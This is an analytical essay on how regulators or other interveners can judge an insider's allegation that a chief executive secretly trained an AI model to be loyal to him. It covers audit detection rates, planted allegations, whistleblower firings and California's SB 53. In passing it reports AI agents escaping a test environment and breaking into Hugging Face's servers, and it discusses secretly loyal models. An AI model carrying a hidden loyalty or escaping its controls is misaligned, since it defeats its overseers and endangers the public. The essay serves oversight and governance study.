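NAVEX counts a report as unsubstantiated only if an investigation proves it inaccurate, and it leaves cases with insufficient information out of the calculation. A claim about a hidden loyalty could easily be one of those excluded cases. The low substantiation rate for retaliation is also hard to interpret. It could be low because employees often mistake ordinary management for revenge, or because retaliation depends on a manager's motive, which, like a secret loyalty, is difficult to prove.

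An investigation that finds nothing should lower the probability only to the extent that it would have found something if the allegation were true. Suppose an audit of the suspect model exposes a real loyalty only 17% of the time, like the best of Lamerton and Roger's black-box techniques, and never raises a false alarm. A clean result is 83% likely if the model has such a loyalty and certain if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 0.83, and the intervener's probability falls only from 45% to 40%. Now suppose a reviewer instead reads all the chief executive's messages, where instructions for a real plot would turn up 90% of the time, and finds none. The probability then falls from 45% to about 7%. A company could describe either result as an investigation that found no evidence.

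### How an honest engineer could be wrong

Large developers divide sensitive projects so that few people see the whole of any one project. One team might write conversations in which a model favours the chief executive, a second might train a small model on them, and a third might try to detect the bias. An engineer who saw only the first team's work could describe it accurately but misunderstand its purpose.

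A screenshot of a restricted job is therefore stronger evidence of a plot at a company that rarely runs such jobs for legitimate research. Suppose a real plot would always produce such a job. If the company runs authorised secret-loyalty experiments about half the time, the chance of seeing such a job without a plot is 50%, and the likelihood ratio is 2. At a company that almost never does this research, the chance might be 2% and the ratio 50. A register of approved experiments, completed before anyone complained, would help a reviewer tell these situations apart. A chief executive could register his plot as safety research, so the reviewer would also have to find out where the trained model went.

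Hearsay weakens a report because retelling can turn an innocent remark into an allegation. For example, a colleague might say that the chief executive wants the model to be "loyal to the company", and by the third retelling the story might be that he wants it to be loyal to him. In the invented case, 5% of false allegations looked as good as the engineer's. If garbled retelling raised that share to 15%, the ratio would drop from 10 to about 3 and the probability from 9% to about 3%. That would still justify keeping the logs, but it would no longer meet the 5% threshold for a review.

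Even an accurate log can mislead. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter Korbak, Wang and Balesni published about a week after OpenAI fired them from its safety staff, gives an example. Jasmine Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but IT failed to. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes. An access log might show only that she had opened an executive's confidential email. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't check this version. The engineer's second screenshot has a similar gap, since it shows which accounts can open a job but not why somebody restricted it.

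### What should make a report count for more

First-hand knowledge helps mainly because it hasn't passed through other people. Knowing who made the report seems to help too. NAVEX found median substantiation rates of 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones in 2025, so the odds were about twice as high for named reports. Reports made through channels other than the web and the hotline, generally in person, reached 60%, against 33% for the hotline. Some of this gap may exist because investigators can ask a known person follow-up questions, so treating all of it as a difference in honesty or accuracy is risky.

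Specific predictions that a reviewer can check are better still, provided they would fail if the innocent explanation were correct. If the engineer correctly gives the job's name, its start time and the account that launched it, that proves the engineer had real access, but an authorised experiment would have all three too. A correct prediction that the loyalty data would turn up in the training set for the next commercial model would be much stronger evidence. If the data turned up there in 80% of real plots and 2% of false allegations, the ratio would be 40, and finding it would raise the probability from 9% to about 80%.

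Documents carry more weight if someone can trace them to their origin. Almost anyone can fake a screenshot of a message. A copy from the company's mail server, with its delivery records, is much harder to fake, but it would prove only that the message is genuine.

People also tend to believe a speaker who gives something up to make a statement. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* describes a good example from 2024. Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement never to criticise it, risking equity worth nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth. The news site Vox then reported that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign such agreements or risk losing their equity. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised and said he had not known about the clause that let OpenAI take back equity, but Vox later reported that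 senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it. OpenAI let Kokotajlo keep his equity.

Kokotajlo's willingness to lose the money was good evidence that he was sincere. Vox's reporting supported what he had disclosed about the exit terms but did not settle his broader worry that OpenAI would behave irresponsibly with advanced AI, and he had not alleged a power grab. Someone's willingness to accept a personal loss makes a lie less likely, but not an honest mistake. Suppose the 5% of false allegations that look as good as the engineer's consist of 2 points of lies and 3 points of mistakes. If the prospect of that loss deterred every liar and no honest witness, the ratio would rise from 10 to about 17, and the probability from 9% to 14%.

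### What can happen to the witness during the wait

An insider's position can get worse while an intervener waits for better evidence. OpenAI's dismissal of Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around 1 October 2026 shows how quickly this can happen. They had not accused the company's leaders of a power grab, so their case shows only what can happen to employees close to a sensitive investigation.

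In July, a group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI and that Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

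OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several policy violations. In a public statement on 9 October, it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI did not specify what information the researchers had mishandled.

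The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. Wang said the company's reason was the executive's email. According to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it, and that they followed the norms of the time. They deny leaking to the press. They also mention a rumour about a board-level memo, which they say the company never raised with them.

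Koch and his co-authors, who help AI whistleblowers and so are not neutral, point out that the firings came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with outside auditors. The timing is weak evidence of motive, however bad it looks, because OpenAI had presumably begun investigating the three before the signing. The two accounts may not conflict on the basic facts, since an employee can break a rule about information while doing valuable safety work, and a company can enforce the rule more eagerly because it dislikes that work.

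The engineer in the invented case would be in a similar position, because taking screenshots of a restricted job probably breaks company policy. A company might fire the engineer for that whether it was innocent or guilty. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had earlier dismissed two other researchers, and in that case too it was unclear what they had leaked. The engineer's dismissal by itself should therefore barely change the probability that the allegation is true.

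Dismissal would, however, weaken the engineer's later evidence. The engineer could no longer look up the job or check the records to answer a reviewer's questions, and any new claim would come from somebody with a grievance. Statements made before the dismissal keep their original weight, so an intervener should take a detailed, dated statement on the first day.

Other staff may also be afraid to raise concerns. Korbak and colleagues believe the firings have had this effect at OpenAI. If they are right, an intervener should treat other employees' silence as weaker evidence against the allegation, and is less likely to hear from a second witness like the data specialist, whose report raised the probability from 9% to 45%.

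These problems can develop faster than an ordinary investigation. NAVEX puts the median time to close a case at 28 days in 2025, up from 21 the year before, and at 68 days for bribery and corruption. Retaliation complaints took 35 days and usually failed. The OpenAI dispute was still going on on 31 October, thirty days after news of the firings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reported that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect the company's whistleblowers. Legal protection may help an employee recover pay or a job, but it won't restore access in time for a review.

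The risk to the witness belongs in d, the loss from delay. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the company fires the engineer during a week's wait, and that firing the engineer would halve the 20 units of loss that a review could avert. The expected loss is 2 units, which raises d from 5 to 7 and lowers the threshold for restricting the model before the review from 80% to 74%. One insider's word still falls far short of that threshold, but it is enough to start the review, and the intervener would do better to start while the engineer still works there.

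## How can a planted allegation be told from a real one?

A planted allegation is a false one that a rival, a foreign state or another interested party introduces deliberately. In the invented case, the engineer's report had about a 9% chance of being true because only 5% of false allegations looked equally convincing. That 5% covered honest mistakes and the occasional lie, but not people who would fabricate convincing reports once they saw that such reports lead to intervention. If a regulator will restrict a model on thin evidence, a competitor can get a product taken off the market by faking two screenshots.

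### What planting does to the arithmetic

Suppose planters raise the share of false allegations that look as good as the engineer's from 5% to 20%, or from 495 to 1,980 in the earlier example. The likelihood ratio falls from 10 to 2.5. Only 50 of the 2,030 reports that look this good are now true, so the probability that the engineer's is true is about 2.5%. The same report still justifies a preservation order, which requires about 1%, but no longer justifies an independent review, which requires about 5%.

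A second witness also becomes less useful. If the data specialist really is independent, her report still multiplies the odds by 8, but the probability that the allegation is true rises to 17% instead of 45%. But someone who can arrange one false witness may be able to arrange two. If every planted allegation came with a supporting witness, the probability after both reports would still be about 2.5%. If a third of them did, it would be about 7%.

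This makes it hard to settle on a low threshold for a harmful step. If an intervener were known to restrict models at a 9% probability that an allegation was true, more people would plant allegations, until a report like the engineer's implied a probability much lower than 9%. If the intervener then ignored such reports, people would have less reason to plant them, but it would also be ignoring real insiders. Changing the threshold doesn't solve this. The intervener has to make convincing reports harder to fake or reduce what people gain by faking them.

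A guilty chief executive could also benefit from planted allegations. He might arrange for a few absurd ones against himself, let journalists debunk them, and expect the public to be tired of the subject when the real one arrives. Earlier discredited allegations should therefore count only slightly against a new one, unless it comes from the same source.

### What foreign states have done

In June 2022, the cybersecurity firm Mandiant exposed a campaign against Lynas, an Australian company that mines rare earths, metals important in electronics and weapons. China dominates the market, and Lynas had a $120 million contract with the US Department of Defense for a plant in Texas. CyberScoop's *Chinese influence operation aimed to protect Beijing's stake in rare earth mining* describes how fake accounts from a pro-China network called DRAGONBRIDGE, some posing as Texans, criticised the plant's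 likely environmental damage. They called for protests. Nobody turned up, so the accounts pretended the protests had happened, according to Insurance Journal's *China Digital Campaign Used Social Media to Target Mining Firms* (2022).

The accounts were not very convincing. Many were created at about the same time, had English-sounding names followed by random characters, and posted identical inspirational quotes. Even so, the targets had trouble investigating. The chief executive of Appia, a Canadian mining company that DRAGONBRIDGE also attacked, told Reuters that his firm heard about the campaign from Mandiant, tried to find out what happened and "couldn't figure out anything". An innocent AI developer might also be unable to show who was behind an allegation, and an intervener shouldn't treat that as a sign of guilt.

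AI companies have since become targets too. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, OpenAI said it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. It also reported that fake accounts had spread claims, which it called entirely false, that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI tech and tariffs* found no sign that the claims had spread beyond the social network X, and compared the campaign to the ones against rare-earths companies.

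This is the closest public example of a foreign state planting an allegation against an AI developer, but the match is loose. The claim was about a data breach, not the company's leaders, and the accounts aimed it at the public instead of taking it to a regulator. OpenAI was also investigating a claim against itself when it found the claim false. It was in a good position to know, but anyone deciding whether to act on such an allegation would want somebody else to check.

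In October 2026, OpenAI reported on a more ambitious operation, which it named Dark Clark. Russian operators tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics there, using ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI rates influence operations on a six-point scale by how far they reach into public discussion. It put the claims about ChatGPT data in Category 1 and Dark Clark in Category 5, the highest rating it had given any operation it disrupted (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*).

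Two methods used in Dark Clark, an operation unrelated to misuse of AI by a developer's leaders, would work against an AI developer. The operators wrote to schools in Peru posing as education officials, and said that some schools held the events they asked for, though they also exaggerated their successes to their superiors, so this may not be reliable. They also ran a fake research centre that paid real researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

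An insider could sincerely report a planted allegation. Suppose someone posing as a colleague sent an engineer a forged message from the chief executive. The engineer would believe it, might give up a great deal of money to report it, and would pass any test of honesty. A reviewer therefore has to check how the message reached the engineer as well as whether the engineer is telling the truth.

### Hostile sources often use true material

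Foreign states often promote true claims, so a state's interest in an allegation doesn't show that the allegation is false. One of the groups that OpenAI banned in June wrote comments saying that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills, and TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) noted in its headline that the facts the group used were true.

Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, examined a similar analysis by Alethea, a company that tracks online threats. He says nearly all of Alethea's examples of foreign influence were translations or reposts of work by American journalists and researchers. Alethea agreed that foreign actors often don't invent things, probably because they don't need to. It also said it had not tried to measure whether the activity had any effect.

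A state that wanted to hurt an American AI company would have reason to promote an allegation that the company's chief executive was planning a power grab even if it were true. If the state would promote the allegation just as eagerly whether or not it was true, its involvement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives the intervener no evidence either way. The state's involvement matters when it supplied the evidence rather than merely repeating it. If a thousand fake accounts start posting about the engineer's report a week after a newspaper printed it, that is no reason to doubt the engineer. The reviewer should be much more suspicious if the same accounts published the screenshots a week before the engineer came forward.

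### Competitors and drug petitions

Competitors usually complain openly and through official channels. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the longest experience with such complaints. Anyone can send the FDA a citizen petition, for example to ask for more tests before it approves a cheaper generic version of a drug. The maker of the brand-name drug has a reason to send one, since even a few extra months without competition can be worth far more than the legal fees.

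The FDA denies most of these petitions. The law professor Michael Carrier and Daryl Wander found that it denied 81% of petitions against generic drugs between 2001 and 2010. A later study by Carrier and Carl Minniti found a 92% denial rate for petitions filed from 2011 to 2015 under section 505(q), which covers those that could delay a generic. A denial doesn't prove that the petitioner acted in bad faith, but companies that keep filing petitions that fail this often presumably benefit from the delay.

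Congress added section 505(q) to the drug law in 2007. It lets companies go on petitioning but removes much of the reward:

- The FDA may not hold up a generic because of a petition unless it finds that a delay is necessary to protect public health.
- It has to answer within a fixed period, originally 180 days and now 150.
- The petitioner must certify, under penalty of perjury, that the petition includes the unfavourable information it knows of. It must also state when it learned the facts it relies on and who is paying for the petition.
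- The FDA may reject a petition outright if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face.

Carrier and Minniti's 92% comes from the years after this reform, so the reform didn't end weak petitions. Punishing the people who file them has also been hard. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission sued the drug company Shire ViroPharma, alleging that it had made 43 submissions to the FDA and brought three lawsuits to keep generic versions of an antibiotic off the market. The courts dismissed the case because the company had stopped years earlier and the commission had not shown that the company was about to start again. They did not decide whether the submissions were a sham.

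The basic design still seems right for allegations against AI developers. An accuser would be entitled to a prompt examination, and the model would stay in use meanwhile unless the intervener found a specific need to restrict it. In the invented case, even an 8% success rate would exceed the 5% threshold for a review. The comparison is weaker on speed, because the FDA already has a generic maker's test data when a petition arrives, while an intervener may have nothing from the developer.

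### Musk and xAI against OpenAI

The best-known dispute between a frontier developer and a competitor is Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. He sued in August 2024, and xAI later joined the case. He alleged that OpenAI's leaders had obtained his donations by promising a charity and then built a for-profit business. The case shows how a court treats a serious allegation from someone who would gain from being believed. However, the allegation was not planted, since Musk made it openly in his own name, and it was not about using models to seize power.

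Musk and xAI asked for an order that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company and from discouraging investors from funding its competitors. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) denied the request. xAI's main evidence about the investors was three newspaper articles. The judge could consider hearsay at this stage but gave the articles little weight, and noted that xAI had not produced a sworn statement from any investor. OpenAI had produced a sworn statement from Sam Altman, who denied the claim and said that some investors would lose access to confidential information if they actively backed a competitor.

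The judge did not reject the evidence because it came from a competitor. But the competitor's finances weakened its claim of harm, since xAI had raised more than $11 billion, partly from OpenAI's own investors, and so was hard to see as starved of funds. She refused the order but offered an expedited schedule for the core claims, which she said would address the issues allegedly more urgent for the public. This is close to the response recommended under the thresholds when the evidence is weak and the accuser has an interest, which is to examine the facts sooner without taking a drastic step.

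An engineer inside a developer would find that standard of evidence harder to meet, because the people who could confirm a secret training run work for the accused. Investors, by contrast, can generally give a sworn statement if they want to, and a company with xAI's money can ask them for one.

xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. It alleged that eight engineers and executives had left xAI for OpenAI in quick succession in 2025, and that two of them had copied source code and other confidential material around the time they accepted their offers. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims on 24 February 2026 and gave xAI until 17 March to try again. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that the complaint described what the employees had done before they joined OpenAI but not what OpenAI itself had done. It did not connect OpenAI to the copying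 or show that OpenAI had received the files.

It would be a mistake to count that dismissal as a false allegation by a competitor, because the employees may well have taken the code. An intervener who treated every failed lawsuit as a lie would badly overestimate how often competitors lie. But the engineer's report could have the same gap, since it could prove that someone ran a strange training job without proving that the chief executive ordered it.

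xAI acted early against one of the employees, Xuechen Li, and obtained a temporary order that kept him from taking any role at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its material. OpenAI withdrew its offer and he never worked there, so xAI could not then argue that OpenAI had used whatever he took. Similarly, keeping a suspect model in the laboratory may prevent the behaviour that would have proved the allegation. Early intervention is usually still worthwhile, but a later failure to find any harm would then be only weak evidence that the allegation was false.

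Beck Reed Riden also describes a case in which the court could rely on indirect evidence. WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused a former chief executive of taking its source code to a new firm, AllRide. WeRide's expert said nobody could have independently developed what AllRide demonstrated only ten weeks after a former employee's last day at WeRide. AllRide had also put its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, where the allegedly stolen code would have needed it. The court granted a preliminary injunction. WeRide's motive as a competitor hardly mattered, because the evidence would have been hard to explain if the allegation were false.

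### A competitor who was right

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money while reporting trades he never made. Harry Markopolos worked for a competing investment firm, which had asked him to match Madoff's returns. He concluded that the returns were impossible and warned the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, several times from 2000 onwards. His 2005 submission listed about thirty red flags.

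In 2009, after Madoff had confessed, the SEC's inspector general found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff's business since 1992 and had never competently investigated whether it was a Ponzi scheme. Staff discounted Markopolos partly because he was neither an investor nor an insider, and because they saw him as a competitor who might want a reward. In 2006, Madoff gave investigators his account number at the clearing house that would have held his clients' shares. He told the inspector general that he had expected this to expose him, but nobody checked the account, and the fraud continued until December 2008.

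Both suspicions about Markopolos may have been reasonable, but they were a poor reason not to make one enquiry. His motive could have affected what he chose to examine and how strongly he stated his claims, but not whether the clearing house held the shares. He understood the fraud because he worked in the same business. Other AI developers are likewise among the few outsiders who could recognise a suspicious training run from its description.

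The calculation can include motive. If convincing false reports are twice as common from people with a competitor's interest as from others, the likelihood ratio for a report like the engineer's falls from 10 to 5, and the probability from 9% to just under 5%. That is roughly the threshold for an independent review and well above the one for a preservation order. A bad motive is therefore a reason for the intervener to check more carefully and, at most, to delay a review until there is a little more evidence, but it can't justify discarding the letter.

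The allegation against Madoff was easier to check than an allegation of a secret loyalty would be. Markopolos worked from public information and mathematics, so the SEC could test his argument without trusting him. Few competitors could offer such an argument about a model they have never been able to examine.

### Calling critics a competitor's agents

A company can claim that a real allegation was planted. Lynas did something like this in 2022, after Mandiant found a network of fake accounts. Lynas said the research showed "direct and mutual engagement" between those accounts and Malaysian activists who opposed the company, according to a statement reproduced in News Hub Asia's *Mandiant reports disinformation campaign, Dragonbridge targets rare earths supply chain*. But there had been real protests against Lynas in Malaysia years earlier, and the fake accounts had recycled photos of them.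 A foreign network can promote activists' message without the activists working for it. Lynas also cited four scientific reviews that had found its Malaysian operations safe, which was a much better answer to its critics because it addressed what they had said.

A cruder example comes from Utah. Kevin O'Leary, the lead investor in a huge planned data centre, said in 2026 that he had "irrefutable" evidence that organisers of the protests against it were proxies for the Chinese government. According to Richards, he later said he had no evidence, and he now faces a defamation suit. Chinese interference in the wider debate was real. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports that about 200 accounts from a suspected Chinese bot farm had tried to turn Americans against AI data centres. It also notes that polls already showed widespread opposition, which 200 accounts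 could hardly have created.

The targets of OpenAI's subpoenas think it used a legal version of this tactic. In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed small nonprofits that had criticised its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. One was Encode, which had three full-time staff and had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Another was the Midas Project, whose founder, Tyler Johnston, says it had no part in the lawsuit.

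In *OpenAI #15*, the blogger thezvi, who is openly hostile to OpenAI, reproduces the nine requests to Encode and both sides' statements. Several requests were about links to Musk or to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, but others were much broader. One was for the sources of all Encode's funding, and another was for all its documents and communications about SB 53, a California bill on AI transparency and whistleblower protection that Encode supported. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, says OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Johnston says OpenAI in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring.

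Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas routine. He said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding and had taken a competitor's side in court, so it was fair to ask who was behind it. He added that requests for "all" documents are standard and that lawyers then negotiate them down. Calvin had already said that Musk did not fund Encode, that the group had never spoken to him, and that a magistrate judge had criticised OpenAI's broader conduct in gathering evidence for the Musk case.

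Kwon's question about Musk was legitimate, because the court would have wanted to know if a competitor had paid for the brief. But Johnston says he would happily have answered a simple question about Musk's money, and answering it did not require a list of former employees. This dispute was not about a power grab, and nobody has established that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. But if a company accused of a power grab could make the same demands, it could identify the engineer behind the allegation by asking for a nonprofit's correspondence. The intervener or a neutral reviewer should instead ask about competitors' money, and should not pass on the names of sources.

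### Checking where the evidence came from

Checking the provenance of evidence, meaning where it came from and who has handled it since, is probably the best protection against planting. It can screen out planted allegations without screening out many true ones.

In the invented case, 2,030 allegations looked like the engineer's once planters were active. Of these, 50 were true, 1,485 were planted and 495 were false for other reasons. Suppose a reviewer looks for the chief executive's message on the company's mail server. The real message turns up in 90% of the true cases, or 45. Planters got a forgery onto the server in only 2% of the planted cases, or about 30. Among the other false allegations, 40%, or 198, involve a genuine message that somebody misread. So 45 of the 273 allegations that pass the check are true, or about 16%.

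If nobody had planted anything, the figure after the same check would have been 45 of 243, or about 19%, so the check has nearly cancelled the effect of planting. The remaining false allegations are mostly ordinary misunderstandings, and asking about the purpose of the training run is more likely to clear those up.

If the message isn't there, the probability falls to about 0.3%, assuming the chief executive hasn't deleted it. If real plotters deleted the message half the time, its absence would lower the probability only from 2.5% to 1.5%. This is another reason to freeze the records before anyone tells the company which message the reviewer is looking for.

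A forger can copy the style of a message far more easily than the records a real training run leaves, such as logs of computer time, data use and other people's schedules. The reviewer could ask for several of these records, preferably from systems that different people control, and some from outside the company, such as a cloud provider's bills. Someone planting an allegation with an insider's help might still pass this check, but recruiting an insider takes much more effort than faking a screenshot.

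### Knowing who the source is

An anonymous email could have come from the engineer, a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. A name makes it much easier for the reviewer to tell which. The reviewer can then check whether the person works at the company and could have seen what they describe. It can ask who is paying them and when they learned the facts, as the FDA does. It can also ask whether anyone suggested that they come forward.

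The accused company doesn't need the source's name for any of this. Under confidential identification, the reviewer knows who the source is, but the company and the public do not. This keeps most of the benefit of identification and reduces the risk of retaliation. Some risk remains because a report about a job that only six people could open more or less identifies its author.

Some real insiders will be too frightened to give anyone their name. An intervener could accept an anonymous report as grounds for a preservation order, or for a review if the report contains details the intervener can check independently. A restriction that would harm the company should wait until someone trustworthy has identified the source or confirmed the important facts without relying on the source.

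### Penalties and profits

Knowingly lying to federal investigators is already a crime in the United States. How well a penalty deters planting depends on what the planter expects to gain. Suppose, as before, that a targeted restriction would bring a competitor 10 units' worth of customers. If the intervener restricts the model in response to half of the reports that look like the engineer's, planting one is worth 5 units on average. If the planter has a 20% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed 25 units to make planting unprofitable.

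If the intervener restricts nothing until a report has passed the provenance check, which only 2% of planted reports do, the expected gain from planting one falls to at most 0.2 units. A penalty of 1 unit is then enough to deter planting, so better checking largely removes the need for a harsh penalty.

Harsh penalties for false allegations also frighten honest people. An engineer who is only moderately sure what some screenshots mean won't report them if being wrong could lead to prison. The penalty should apply only to someone who knew the allegation was false, and the intervener should say so in advance. Even then, a foreign intelligence officer abroad has very little to fear from it.

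The more reliable method against a foreign state or most competitors is to respond in a way that doesn't help them. A confidential preservation order takes no customers from the accused developer. Neither does a confidential review, provided that the reviewers don't work for a competitor and can keep the developer's secrets. Someone might plant an allegation to prompt a review and steal those secrets. If a government restricts a developer's model because of a competitor's allegation, it could also refuse to give that competitor the contracts the developer loses.

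A planter might still want to waste the developer's time. A hostile state could send a new allegation every week, each of which would cost the company some legal fees and worry a few executives. An intervener can limit this by asking for a new, checkable fact before it starts another review. The intervener could leave the first preservation order in place, because keeping the logs costs very little.

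## What do current laws require before an authority may act?

An intervener may decide that a 9% chance of a plot justifies an independent review but have no legal power to order one. Laws that grant such powers rarely mention a probability. They use phrases like "reasonable cause to believe" or "appears credible", and the same phrase can be the test for very different things. An insider must hold a certain belief to be protected from retaliation. An agency needs some basis to open an investigation, and usually a stronger one to restrict a model. If a court finds that a whistleblower had "reasonable cause", that may save the whistleblower's job, but it doesn't mean that anyone has found the allegation likely to be true.

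Most of these laws cover particular dangers or people, and few fit a power grab by a company's leaders well. This limited coverage is often a bigger obstacle to acting than the level of proof required.

### What the insider must believe

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over the employee or the reported problem. To be protected, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" either that the developer has violated SB 53's safety rules or that its activities put the public in "specific and substantial danger" through a "catastrophic risk".

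Both defined terms are narrow. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
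- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

A chief executive's plot to seize power fits this list poorly. If he directs the model himself, it is under human oversight. A secretly loyal model might count as evading its developer's control if the developer is the company rather than its chief executive, but that argument is technical and could fail. Even if it succeeded, a quiet seizure of power might not kill anyone or damage any property.

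The engineer in the invented case would do better to allege a violation of SB 53 itself. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers, among other things, how the company protects unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". A hidden training run has probably broken those rules or made the company's public statements about them false. The company could reply that a modification ordered by the chief executive was authorised, but the engineer only needs reasonable cause to think otherwise.

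The engineer may not be a covered employee, since training models is not obviously the same job as managing the risk of safety incidents. The engineer could fall back on an older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls the most important existing protection for employees of frontier companies. It covers workers generally if they have reasonable cause to believe that their information discloses a violation of the law, and SB 53 expressly leaves it in place for employees outside its own definition. LawAI's main complaint is that section 1102.5 doesn't cover serious dangers that break no law. So an engineer who reports that the company has ignored its published framework is much better protected than one who reports a threat to democracy.

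Legal protection for sharing the screenshots also depends on who receives them. LawAI explains that federal law gives immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity would not cover sending the same screenshots to a journalist.

SB 53 sets a lower standard for complaints inside the company. A large developer must let covered employees report anonymously if they believe "in good faith" that such a danger or violation exists, and must update them monthly on what it has done. Officers and directors see these reports at least quarterly, except any whom the report accuses. The engineer's complaint should therefore bypass the chief executive, although people who work for him would still receive it.

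### Did the late amendments gut SB 53?

San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in December 2025 that amendments had narrowed the bill's whistleblower rules a few weeks before the governor signed it. Early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or officer, but amendments made between 2 and 5 September replaced that list with the term "covered employee". The governor's expert panel had recommended protecting contractors and third parties too, and federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already protect contractors.

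The critics are right that protection should extend beyond safety staff, because the people likely to notice a secret loyalty, such as the data specialist in the invented case, often work in other roles. Sunny Gandhi of the nonprofit Encode, who co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that if too many people had protection, many more might use it unfairly against the companies, which also wanted to keep their trade secrets. But protecting a report doesn't oblige anyone to believe it, and a few more weak reports do little harm if the first response is a confidential check.

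Under the enacted text, a protected employee can report a foreseeable risk or a violation of the law, and neither requires anyone to have been hurt. San Francisco Public Press reported that the law mostly protects reports of harm that has already happened, and Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball". Both seem to be wrong. Most of the law's listed critical safety incidents do involve actual injury or damage, but that list determines which employees are protected, not what they can report. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, was vague when the newspaper asked him about this, but he was right that an employee can report before the harm occurs.

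In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, but the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. That is unsurprising, because most of the incidents a developer must report involve death or injury. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, and in August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. This would help with models that misbehave on their own, but the change OpenAI described addressed break-ins to other people's systems, not misuse of models by executives.

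California's legislature ended its session on 31 August. Its best-known AI measures, AB 1405 and SB 813, create a state-recognised system of AI audits (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). Insiders might eventually be able to take concerns to independent auditors as well.

SB 53's strongest provisions apply after a company has retaliated. The employee must show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. A court can order temporary relief before the trial if it has reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law, and it must consider whether the dismissal will deter other employees from speaking up. Temporary relief could keep the engineer available as a witness, though probably not in the first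 week.

### The federal whistleblower bill

US federal law has no general protection for private-sector whistleblowers. Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe is an AI security vulnerability, a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to members of Congress, among others.

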